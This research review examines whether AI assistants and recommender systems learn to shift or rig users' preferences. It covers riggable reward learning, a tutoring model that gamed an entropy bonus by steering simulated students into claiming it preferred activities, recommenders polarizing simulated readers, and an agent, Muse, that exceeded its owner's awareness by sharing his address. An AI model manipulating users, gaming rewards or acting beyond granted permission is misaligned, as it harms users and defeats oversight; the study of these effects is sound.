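Experiments with robots show that a system can learn to shift what people do over repeated encounters. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) had people build towers of blocks alongside a robot arm. The robot received more reward when the two towers matched and the blocks were easy for it to reach. Although the reward had no term for influencing people, the robot could do well by choosing its own blocks so that its partner would reach for the ones that were convenient for the robot.

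Parekh and Losey argue that the methods of Xie and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, which worked with robot partners, fail to influence real people because they assume everyone reacts the same way. In this task and a game of tag, Parekh and Losey's method earned more reward with real people than earlier methods did. The experiments measured the robot's reward and people's strategies, but a person might reach for a convenient block and still prefer another one.

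*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when preferences can change. In its model, θ covers anything that affects a person's judgment, including beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can affect its next value. Someone then has to decide which version of the person should judge the result.

In their example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob's original self rates the first showing at −100 points, but once changed, he rates each further showing at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them breaks even at the second showing and comes out ahead at the third. If it plans at least three steps ahead, converting him maximizes its total.

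The system gains from converting Bob because, once converted, he is easier to please. He doesn't become more predictable, since he always rejects the content before his conversion and always approves of it afterwards. The traveler's two wishes, by contrast, are equally easy to satisfy, so the assistant gains only from knowing which one to expect. A system that can change preferences may have either incentive, or both.

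Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can change only from the first to the second. They prove that if the system can get more reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then causing the change is the best policy over a long enough period. Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait, for example, brings reward immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead accounts for the resulting loss of trust.

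They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | What it counts | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person judges it at the time | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | Every step, as the person judges it at the end | Favors any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | Every step, as the person judged things at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
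| Natural-shifts reward | Each step, as the person would have judged it without the system's influence | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, as long as preferences develop as they would have anyway | Often permits almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step | Still favors clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step, as judged by one chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
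| Unambiguous desirability | Only policies at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could have | May leave inaction as the only choice |

Judging by initial preferences looks like the closest match to a standard assistance game, but it can make people more predictable. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. This standard can also push people away from their starting point. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he becomes.

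Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective can settle the question, but they note that people help one another acceptably without a theory that settles it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, measured as the distance between probability distributions. Some of these distances don't depend on whether a person becomes more or less predictable, so moving the traveler from 50–50 to 90–10 would count the same as moving her back. A limit based on such a distance would restrict making people more predictable only as much as it restricted the reverse. It would also restrict a good teacher unless the baseline allowed for one. The paper suggests that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education.

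### Learning that an agent can rig

A system may not need to change anyone's preferences if it can choose which evidence decides its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who will become a banker or a doctor depending on what a parent says. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success is worth 10 points as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child earns more by asking the mother, and so chooses a career while appearing to learn which one is right.

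Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. They show that such an agent may even accept a guaranteed loss. For example, if asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 9 points is more than 1.

A process is called *uninfluenceable* if the answer depends only on facts that the agent can't affect. For example, if the parents always agree, the child learns the same thing from either one. The standard assistance game has this property because θ is fixed from the start. An assistant that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect a question to move them in any particular direction.

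In a small simulated world, the agent could walk to a pile of money, to a stethoscope or to either parent, and each move lost it 0.1 points. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It remained formally undecided and took the money, for an apparent score of 4.9 points. Judged by the answer the parents would have given, its score was −0.1, while going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. The agent preserved its uncertainty because that let it pursue the easier goal, whereas a predictability reward would favor reducing the uncertainty.

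They propose that the agent pursue the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as always asking the mother. They compare this to telling an agent to follow the instructions that someone would have put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own instructions, but it would gain nothing by doing so. Similarly, the assistant would book the seats the traveler would have wanted if it had never tried to persuade her.

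In the simulation, an agent trained this way went directly to the right goal, but it already had the answer the mother would give. A real assistant would have to estimate what the traveler would have wanted, and it can't observe that once it has influenced her. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, the process is almost certainly riggable. Designers would therefore have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking the person.

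## What happens when a personal assistant is rewarded for modeling its user?

The hypothetical car that made every driver aggressive would have earned its reward for certainty without learning anyone's original style. Something similar happened in an experiment with a chatbot. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach topics such as the circulatory system. To get it to find out how each student liked to learn and then teach that way, they gave it a bonus based on what another model inferred about the student.

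### A bonus for knowing the student

A small language model played the students. For each lesson, the researchers told it to prefer either stories or hands-on activities. A reward model scored the finished conversation, as in ordinary RLHF, but the score did not take the student's learning style into account. After every turn, a classifier (a language model kept fixed throughout training) estimated the probability of each style from the conversation so far.

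The bonus was meant to solve two problems. The conversation score arrives only at the end, so it gives little information about which early question helped. Training on a mixed population also tends to produce a teacher that suits the majority.

Wan and colleagues tried several bonuses. Let p(u) be the probability the classifier assigns to style u before a turn, p′(u) the probability after it, and u* the student's true style. The last two columns give each bonus when the classifier goes from 50–50 to 90% sure of one style. Bonuses that use logarithms are in bits.

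| Bonus | Formula for two styles | 90% sure and right | 90% sure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p′(u*) − ½ | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Rise in accuracy | p′(u*) − p(u*) | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Rise in log accuracy | log₂ p′(u*) − log₂ p(u*) | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| Low entropy | 1 + Σ p′(u) log₂ p′(u) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Information gain | Σ p′(u) log₂ [p′(u) / p(u)] | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The three accuracy bonuses are *grounded*, meaning they depend on the student's true style. The other two depend only on the classifier's predictions, so a teacher gets the same bonus whether it makes the classifier confidently right or confidently wrong.

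### The teacher that insisted on experiments

Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, evaluated the teachers by comparing pairs of lessons. In one test it judged which lesson better suited the student's preferred style, and in the other it judged general quality. The table gives the share of comparisons each teacher won against a baseline trained without a bonus.

| Bonus | Adapting to story-loving students | Adapting to hands-on students | General quality, all students |
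|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Rise in accuracy | 94% | 56.5% | 40.25% |
| Rise in log accuracy | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Information gain | 66.5% | 81.5% | 33% |
| Low entropy | 0.5% | 96% | 64.75% |

The teacher rewarded for low entropy taught nearly everyone through hands-on activities, which suited the students who liked them but almost never the others. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and explain that the teacher was trying to make the classifier confident that the student belonged to one particular type.

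In a sample lesson, the student says it loves stories and games, and suggests a story about a video-game character. The teacher answers that it prefers hands-on learning "too", though the student hasn't said so, and proposes building experiments. The student agrees and says, "I learn best when I can actually do things." They spend the rest of the lesson on activities such as modeling the circulatory system in playdough.

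If every student ends up talking this way, the entropy of the preferences they express falls from 1 bit to zero. But the researchers' instruction that the student prefer stories hasn't changed. The teacher only had to change what the student said to earn the bonus.

The test of general quality would not have revealed the problem. The low-entropy teacher beat the baseline and all four of the other teachers on that test. The judge's instructions covered clarity, enthusiasm and active participation, but not learning styles. Even the test of adaptation would not have revealed the problem without separate results for each group, because the low-entropy teacher won 48.25% of those comparisons overall, close to a tie.

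The way Wan and colleagues chose which version to test may have strengthened the effect. From each training run, they took the saved versions with the highest bonuses and kept the one with the best conversation quality. For the low-entropy teacher, neither criterion depended on the student's true style. Choosing versions this way added a second layer of selection, like the one that exposed hidden incentives in the simulated news recommender.

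All three grounded bonuses produced teachers that adapted better than the baseline to both kinds of student. However, the plain accuracy bonus rewarded the teacher on every turn, so the teacher learned to prolong conversations, and two of the three grounded teachers did worse than the baseline on general quality.

The evidence is limited. A small language model played the students, and it may be much easier to lead than a person. There were only two learning styles, another model did the judging, and the paper reports one teacher per bonus, so luck in training could explain some of the differences. A second task, in which an adviser chooses among eight exercise plans, has more varied users, but the paper gives a success rate only for a scripted adviser (88%). The experiment shows that training can lead to this shortcut, but it can't show how often real students would go along with it.

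### When certainty is a poor guide to accuracy

Rewarding certainty would be reasonable if the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy. A classifier that is 90% confident and right nine times in ten gains an average of 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.53 bits, of log accuracy, which equals the information-gain bonus. The grounded and ungrounded bonuses differ only when the classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

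A teacher can make a classifier overconfident by pushing students toward a particular answer. Suppose that after a firm push toward experiments, 99% of hands-on students and 95% of story-loving students say they learn best by doing. A classifier that knew about the push would treat that answer as almost no evidence, raising the probability of a hands-on student only from 50% to 51%. One that takes the answer at face value might raise it to 90%, and the teacher would receive the bonus.

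Better reasoning by the classifier would remove this incentive, unless a push could really change students' preferences, as hard braking changed the drivers.

Ungrounded bonuses don't always fail, since the teacher rewarded for information gain adapted well to both groups. Wan and colleagues don't explain why it did better than the low-entropy teacher. The information-gain formula can also be exploited, because moving the classifier from 90% confidence in one style to 90% confidence in the other earns 2.54 bits, nearly five times as much as first reaching 90% confidence.

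*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) trains models to ask good questions in games such as 20 Questions. It rewards both the expected information gain of each question and the outcome, because information gain alone doesn't show whether the search succeeds. The hidden answer in such a game is fixed, so an outcome reward encourages the model to find the true answer.

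Wan and colleagues knew each student's style because they had assigned it. A company training an assistant for real people would have to ask users for their preferences or infer them from what they do later. If the label for each student were the activity they chose at the end of the lesson, a teacher could also score well on accuracy by talking everyone into experiments. Basing a reward on people's behavior therefore protects them only if the assistant can't influence that behavior.

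### Why the shaping theorem gave no protection

Adding a bonus to speed up learning is known as *reward shaping*. Wan and colleagues cite a theorem under which a bonus of the right form leaves the best policy unchanged, but reward shaping can go badly wrong. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding robot that got a bonus for moving toward a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal.

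In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of bonus that prevents this:

bonus = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ, the *potential*, is a number that the designer assigns to each state, such as closeness to the goal. γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. A robot that approaches the goal and then retreats now gains a bonus and loses it again. When the bonuses from a whole episode of N steps are added up, with later ones discounted, all the potentials in between cancel:

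total bonus = γᴺ Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The first state's potential is the same whatever the learner does. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the discounted potential of later states shrinks to zero. The bonus then changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Eck and colleagues extended the result to potentials that depend on a learner's beliefs, the version Wan and colleagues use. Classifier errors don't invalidate the proof, because the classifier's output is still a function of the conversation.

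The low-entropy bonus, however, rewards certainty itself on every turn. Because it isn't a difference between potentials, the rewards from successive turns add up instead of canceling. If the classifier is 90% sure throughout a ten-turn lesson, the teacher receives a total of 5.3 bits, whichever style the classifier favors. Wan and colleagues list this bonus outside the family of rewards that the theorem covers.

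Lessons also end, so part of the final potential stays in the total. With a γ of 0.9, about 35% of it remains after ten turns. Setting the potential to zero at the end removes this remainder, and Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is necessary even when a time limit cuts an episode short. Wan and colleagues don't describe this step, so their bonuses for a rise in accuracy also reward the teacher for finishing the lesson with the classifier right, which is harmless or even useful. A bonus for a *fall* in entropy would reward it for finishing with the classifier certain, right or wrong. Replacing the low-entropy bonus with one for the change in entropy would therefore have stopped the rewards from accumulating, but the teacher would still have gained by steering its students.

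The conversation score did not account for learning styles, so a policy could earn the highest score without adapting to them. A bonus that met every condition might have helped training find such a policy sooner, but it would not have made adapting more rewarding than not adapting. The large gains from the grounded bonuses suggest that they did change what training favored, for the better. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping reward gives a model something new to exploit.

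### Predicting what a phone user does next

An assistant that observes a real person has no label for their learning style, but it can check its guesses against what they do next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, 2026) trained a model to predict a user's next actions, using records from 20 people who had let researchers capture their phone screens. The records contain 1.9 million screenshots from about 1,800 hours of use over four weeks. A vision-language model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds.

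The predictor, LongNAP, reads the user's last 16 actions and writes a note about what the user seems to be doing. It uses the note to search its memory for earlier observations of the same user, revises its reasoning, and predicts the next eight actions. Another language model compares this prediction with what the user did and scores it from 0 to 1. This score is LongNAP's reward. Shaikh and colleagues describe the method as simply waiting to see whether the user does what the model predicted.

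They trained a separate predictor for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. The average score was 0.38, against 0.27 for the best competing method, a commercial model that saw examples of the user's past behavior. About 17.1% of predictions scored at least 0.5, meaning they got the main activity right but might miss details or the order. Among the tenth of predictions with the highest confidence, 25.9% scored that well. At these rates, an assistant that acted on every prediction would usually do the wrong thing, though people can do thousands of different things on a phone at any moment.

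Some users were easier to predict than others, with individual scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two highest scores was for a person who used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. Even the commercial model, without any special training, scored at least 0.40 on this user. The score was 0.39 for a person who looked at houses by day and switched between social media apps at night. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that some users are inherently more predictable because they repeat similar tasks every day.

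The reward is therefore higher for people with repetitive habits, which makes it a predictability reward if the system can affect those habits. In this experiment it couldn't, because the users' actions date from March and April 2021 and were already fixed when the predictor was trained. Training could only reward the predictor for modeling these people better.

### When the predictor also acts

Shaikh and colleagues also released two demonstrations that could create such an influence. powerNAP keeps training in the background on what the user is doing now, and SleepWalk passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that carries them out on the computer. The researchers don't report training the two together, so the danger described here is an inference from how the parts work, not an experimental result.

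Suppose the combined system predicts that a researcher will open Slack and message her coauthors, and the agent does this for her. If the recorder doesn't separate the agent's actions from hers, the prediction comes true by definition and gets a high score. If it does separate them, she still finds Slack open with a conversation under way, and may carry on from there. In both cases, the prediction affects the behavior that determines the reward.

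LongNAP's training method would then favor some kinds of influence over others. It generates four predictions, compares their scores, and makes the better ones more likely. If the agent carried out one of the four, that one would tend to score highest. If the researcher became more predictable in general, all four scores would rise together, leaving the comparison unchanged. Training would therefore mostly reward predictions that people go along with when the agent acts on them. Eight actions also take only about two minutes, so the reward wouldn't directly favor changing her habits over months, though they could change as a side effect.

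The user might also want to break some of her habits. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of habitual procrastinators, who may not want a system that predicts they will procrastinate and then helps them do it. They compare the problem to filter bubbles on social media and sycophancy in chatbots.

Other researchers are moving from predicting toward acting. *PersonalAlign* (2026) only predicts what a user intends, but describes a hypothetical phone that would open the right work app when its owner reaches the office. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents predict, from screenshots and a user profile, what the user is likely to "execute or desire next". What a user does and what they want can differ, as the procrastinator shows. Coco, the assistant in *Deep Personalization* (2026), continuously watches the desktop, infers the user's immediate goal, and decides whether to call a second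 agent to help.

Researchers often test such assistants on simulated users. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, built simulated users who move through apps on their own, and 143 tasks that test whether an assistant works out their goals and steps in at the right time. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and instead updates a set of numbers for each user based on how the user responds. It cautions that simulated users may be unrealistically patient and insist on their preferences too formulaically.

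A simulated user that behaves formulaically is easier to predict than a person, and if its preferences never change, it can't be used to test whether an assistant would change them. The simulated student in the teaching experiment may have had the opposite flaw, since it adopted the teacher's preference after a single suggestion. Results from simulations therefore depend heavily on how easily swayed the designers make their users.

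*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalization but warns of "preference laundering". In this scenario, an assistant gradually shifts what users want toward what is commercially or politically valuable, and then appears to be serving their wishes. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't measure such a shift.

### What companies disclose about their personal agents

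In September 2026, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse, and OpenAI launched personal agents called dots. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on", and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says each has its own computer and works across the apps a user connects.

*Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that Muse by default lets Meta train its models on people's interactions, though users can turn this off. Meta also plans an option that would hide the data even from the company. It expects to make money from Muse mainly from a small fee on transactions. Such a fee gives Meta a reason to want more purchases, whether or not they are easy to predict.

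OpenAI's Dots agents launched on GPT-6 Astra, a model the company already had, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). This suggests that a dot gets to know its user mainly through stored information, without a separately trained model for each person. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that users can stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received.

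Stored information can still reach later models through training. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* says that users can opt out of having their conversations used for training. OpenAI said that the training data for two older models, o3 and o4-mini, included information that users "provide or generate". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this disclosure a score of zero for how well it explained where the data came from.

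These statements describe data and privacy settings, not the rewards used in training, so they do not show whether either company rewards its agent for predicting users.

Personal agents already make it harder to tell from the record what their users did themselves. Grantham-Philips describes how Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. He had given it "always allow" permissions without realizing how far they went. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and sent a message from his account saying he was there when the buyer arrived, all without his knowledge. A predictor trained on that account's activity would learn that Robb accepts such offers and meets buyers late at night, unless the records showed which messages the agent had written.

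## Do recommender systems make their users more predictable?

Personal agents are new, but recommender systems have been choosing what people watch, read and hear for decades. Russell holds that these systems make people's clicks more predictable because they get more clicks from predictable people. His view combines three claims that need different evidence.

To show that recommenders change people, researchers have to assign feeds at random and then measure something beyond clicks on the feed, such as opinions or what people look for on their own.

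To show that a change to a recommender system makes people more predictable, researchers have to measure how uncertain a person's next choice is, given their history. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) converts this conditional entropy into an effective number of options. Three bits, for example, equal the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely items. Varied choices can still be predictable. A listener who strictly alternates between jazz and news divides her time evenly, but anyone who knows what she played last can predict what comes next, so her effective number of options is one. Everyone in the comparison also needs the same items to choose from, since a person can look predictable just because the app shows her fewer items.

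To show that training selects for changes that make users more predictable, researchers need to compare the recommender with a second one, trained the same way but in a setting where recommendations can't change users. If both recommend the same things, any effect on users is a side effect. Researchers have come close to this test only in simulations.

### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define a recommender as exploiting *user tampering* if it ever recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training if recommendations didn't affect users' preferences.

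They then trained a recommender on simulated readers. It shows each reader 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A "strong left" reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. The recommender sees only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the reader clicked on. Articles from the opposing side gradually make partisan readers more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

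The recommender learned by Q-learning, here in its standard form, which keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow each recommendation in each situation. After every step, the algorithm moves that estimate toward

reward now + γ × best estimated total from the next situation

where γ is the discount factor. A click late in the session raises the estimate for the step before it, and over many sessions the credit passes back to the early recommendations that made the click more likely.

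The trained recommender showed left-wing readers left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on these. It then showed them left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. Centrists, whom it had no means of polarizing, mostly got what they already liked. The recommender followed the same strategy with partisan readers unlike any in its training.

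This can increase total clicks. Suppose that seven right-wing articles raise a strong-left reader's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 75%. Showing those seven instead of left-wing articles loses 7 × 0.3, or 2.1 clicks, but the recommender gains 15 × 0.35, or 5.25 clicks, over the next 15 articles. A recommender that counted only the next click would show left-wing articles from the start.

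Whether the reader has become more predictable depends on what one is predicting. The entropy of whether she clicks on a given left-wing article falls only from 0.97 to 0.81 bits, and it wouldn't fall at all if her chance of clicking stopped at 60%. But if she saw equal numbers of articles from all three sources, the entropy of the source of her next click would fall from 1.25 to 0.95 bits. The second measure is closer to what Russell had in mind, though the recommender was rewarded for clicks and not for either kind of predictability.

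Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarization rule themselves, basing it loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, which the neural-network versions in commercial use may not. The simulation therefore shows which strategy earns the most reward if people react this way. Tampering earned little more reward than a crude baseline that picked articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Still, every time they repeated the training, it settled on the tampering strategy.

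### Penalizing drift from a baseline

In a second simulation, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) designed the users so that predictability would be rewarded. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they wanted to forecast, before a new recommender was launched, how it would shift users' preferences, and to train it not to shift them.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers estimated them from behavior. They generated 10,000 records of what simulated users saw and chose, and used three quarters of them to train a neural network that estimates a user's next preferences. A fixed formula turns that estimate into a forecast of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the forecasts fit the records. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick what to show, used the network to simulate the user's choice, added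 both to the history and repeated the process. On a real platform, the designers would have to guess the formula that links preferences to choices.

The penalty compares how much users enjoy what they choose now with how much they would have enjoyed the same items under a baseline set of preferences. One baseline is the preferences they started with. The other is the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural" shifts. If each gap counts for a third, the objective becomes

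now − ⅓(now − initial) − ⅓(now − natural) = ⅓(now + initial + natural)

The penalized recommender therefore does best with items that suit the user by all three standards. The table gives average totals per simulated user.

| Preferences used to score the items | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
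| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, by showing items that would not have appealed to its users at the start. The penalty reversed this, but engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but it leaves the recommender with less engagement than the short-horizon version, so a company that depends on engagement is unlikely to adopt the penalty voluntarily.

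Those figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Training on the estimated user model worked nearly as well, with the penalty raising the score by initial preferences from −1.24 to 5.61. The model was less reliable as a warning system. It estimated a score by initial preferences of 1.28 for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender in the table, when the true score was −0.08, although it still ranked the penalized version higher.

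In this simulation, tastes are directions on a circle, and users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. When a user chooses between an item that matches her taste perfectly and an unrelated one, both equally common in her feed, she picks the match 73% of the time at one point on the circle and 98% of the time at another. The entropy of her choice is therefore 0.84 bits at the first point and 0.13 at the second. The long-horizon recommender moved users toward the second point, although with random recommendations they drifted toward the first. The short-horizon recommender also pushed them toward the second point, but less.

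Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they varied consistency to display an incentive to make users more predictable, and that real settings may not have this incentive. Their simulated users also adopt whatever preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. Like the results from Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, these are early results about what training can find when researchers specify how users change. They can't show that real people change this way.

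### Do feeds change real people?

The best recent evidence that recommender systems can make their users more predictable comes from X, formerly Twitter. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people who had been using the chronological one 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

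The University of St.Gallen reports that turning the algorithm off had no effect on attitudes. One likely reason is that the algorithm had also changed which accounts people followed, and people still see those accounts in a chronological feed. This may help explain an earlier result from Meta, recounted by Bocconi University, that turning off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on political attitudes. That experiment couldn't show how the algorithm had affected people when they were first exposed to it.

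The result from X supports the claim that feeds change people, but it is little evidence about predictability, because a shift in the average can raise or lower entropy. If the share of a group prioritizing Republican issues rose by 4.7 percentage points, a member's answer would become slightly harder to guess if the share started at 40% (entropy rises from 0.97 to 0.99 bits), but easier if it started at 60% (entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.94 bits). The algorithm also did not significantly increase polarization, which is how Russell describes users becoming more predictable.

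Evidence from YouTube gives Russell's account less support. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on an imitation of the site. Recommendations rigged to create filter bubbles and "rabbit holes" had only limited effects on people's views. But participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and Russell's argument concerns months or years.

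Another approach is to audit what the algorithm recommends. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports on a study whose co-author Manoel Ribeiro concluded that people who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. This is evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing its typical user toward the extremes at the time. It doesn't explain how those users developed their tastes, which earlier recommendations may have influenced.

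### A narrower supply or a narrower person?

If a café stops selling coffee, a woman who used to alternate between tea and coffee will order tea every day. If she goes back to alternating when coffee returns, the café limited her options but didn't narrow her tastes. Studies of what people stream can confuse limited options with narrower tastes.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, a shelf on the app's home page offered them ten podcasts. One group got podcasts that a neural network had picked based on their music listening, and the other got podcasts popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalization raised podcast streams by 28.90%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the entropy of the categories they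 listened to was 11.51% lower with personalization.

Holtz and colleagues point out a flaw in that comparison. Personalization also led more people to try podcasts, so the two groups of listeners contain different kinds of people. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast either way, and entropy still fell, by about 0.1 bits. If the comparison includes everyone, with non-listeners counted as zero, entropy instead rises by 21.16%, because fewer people in the personalized group streamed nothing.

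Each listener's podcasts became more alike, while listeners became more different from one another, by 5.96% on the paper's measure. This should make it easier for Spotify to predict what people will stream, because it knows who is listening. Someone who didn't know the listener wouldn't necessarily be any better than before at guessing the category of a random stream.

There was a hint that users' own tastes had narrowed. The entropy of what they streamed from other parts of the app, which the experiment did not change, was 3.31% lower, though they may have been returning to shows they had found on the shelf. When the experiment ended, both groups again saw similar amounts of podcast content, and the differences between them shrank quickly or disappeared. This suggests that Spotify had narrowed the supply of podcasts rather than users' tastes. However, two weeks is a short time to change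 anyone's taste, and the shelf disappeared as soon as a user streamed or followed a podcast.

A lasting effect doesn't prove that people have changed, either. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to sleep by promoting clips, between 1 and 5 a.m., of celebrities telling them to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to discover that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then changed their feeds. On this reading, the system learned about tastes that viewers already had. But a real change in taste could have produced much the same data.

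Improvements to a recommender don't necessarily narrow what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received every improvement. With the improvements, people played 0.62% more titles in total and 1.2% more distinct titles. Viewing across the platform also became less concentrated, as the chance that two randomly chosen plays were of the same title fell by 1.2%. All the researchers worked for Netflix at the time. The experiment compared two recommenders, so it can't show what people would watch without one.

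Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used a statistical model of two million Netflix users to estimate the effects of replacing Netflix's recommendation algorithm. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase the variety of what people watch. Going back to the kind of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier would reduce engagement by 4% and greatly reduce variety. But the model takes viewers' tastes as given, and years of Netflix's recommendations may already have shaped them.

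Results also vary with what people are choosing. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports a simulation based on real data in which relying more on recommendations made individuals' listening on Last.fm more varied, whatever the algorithm. The effects on Amazon purchases were small and differed between algorithms.

All these studies measure variety, but a viewer who plays more distinct titles may still be easier to predict if each title can be guessed from the one before. The Spotify and Netflix experiments don't report how uncertain people's next choices were, given their histories. On the evidence so far, recommenders sometimes narrow and sometimes broaden what people consume, and nobody has shown that they make people more predictable when everyone has the same options.

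### Would training favor changing people?

Training a recommender to rank items by the chance of an immediate click doesn't reward it for giving up a click today to make a user more predictable next month. Even if training counted later clicks, the benefit would be hard to detect among everything else that changes people's tastes, while showing people what they already like gets clicks immediately. The sleep campaign suggests that easy gains of this second kind remain, since a large platform had apparently overlooked a taste that many of its users already had.

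This objection is weaker for companies that reward long-term results. Carroll and colleagues list YouTube and Meta among those working on reinforcement learning for recommendations. Netflix optimizes proxies for long-term retention, such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, according to Aridor and colleagues, and it tests each change before adopting it. If such tests run for weeks, they could favor versions that change their users, even if each version is trained only to optimize the next play. Similar selection exposed hidden incentives in simulated learners.

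But an objective with a long horizon does not necessarily reward predictability. Holtz and colleagues cite research finding that Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety causes users to stay, a company that optimizes for retention has a reason to broaden their tastes.

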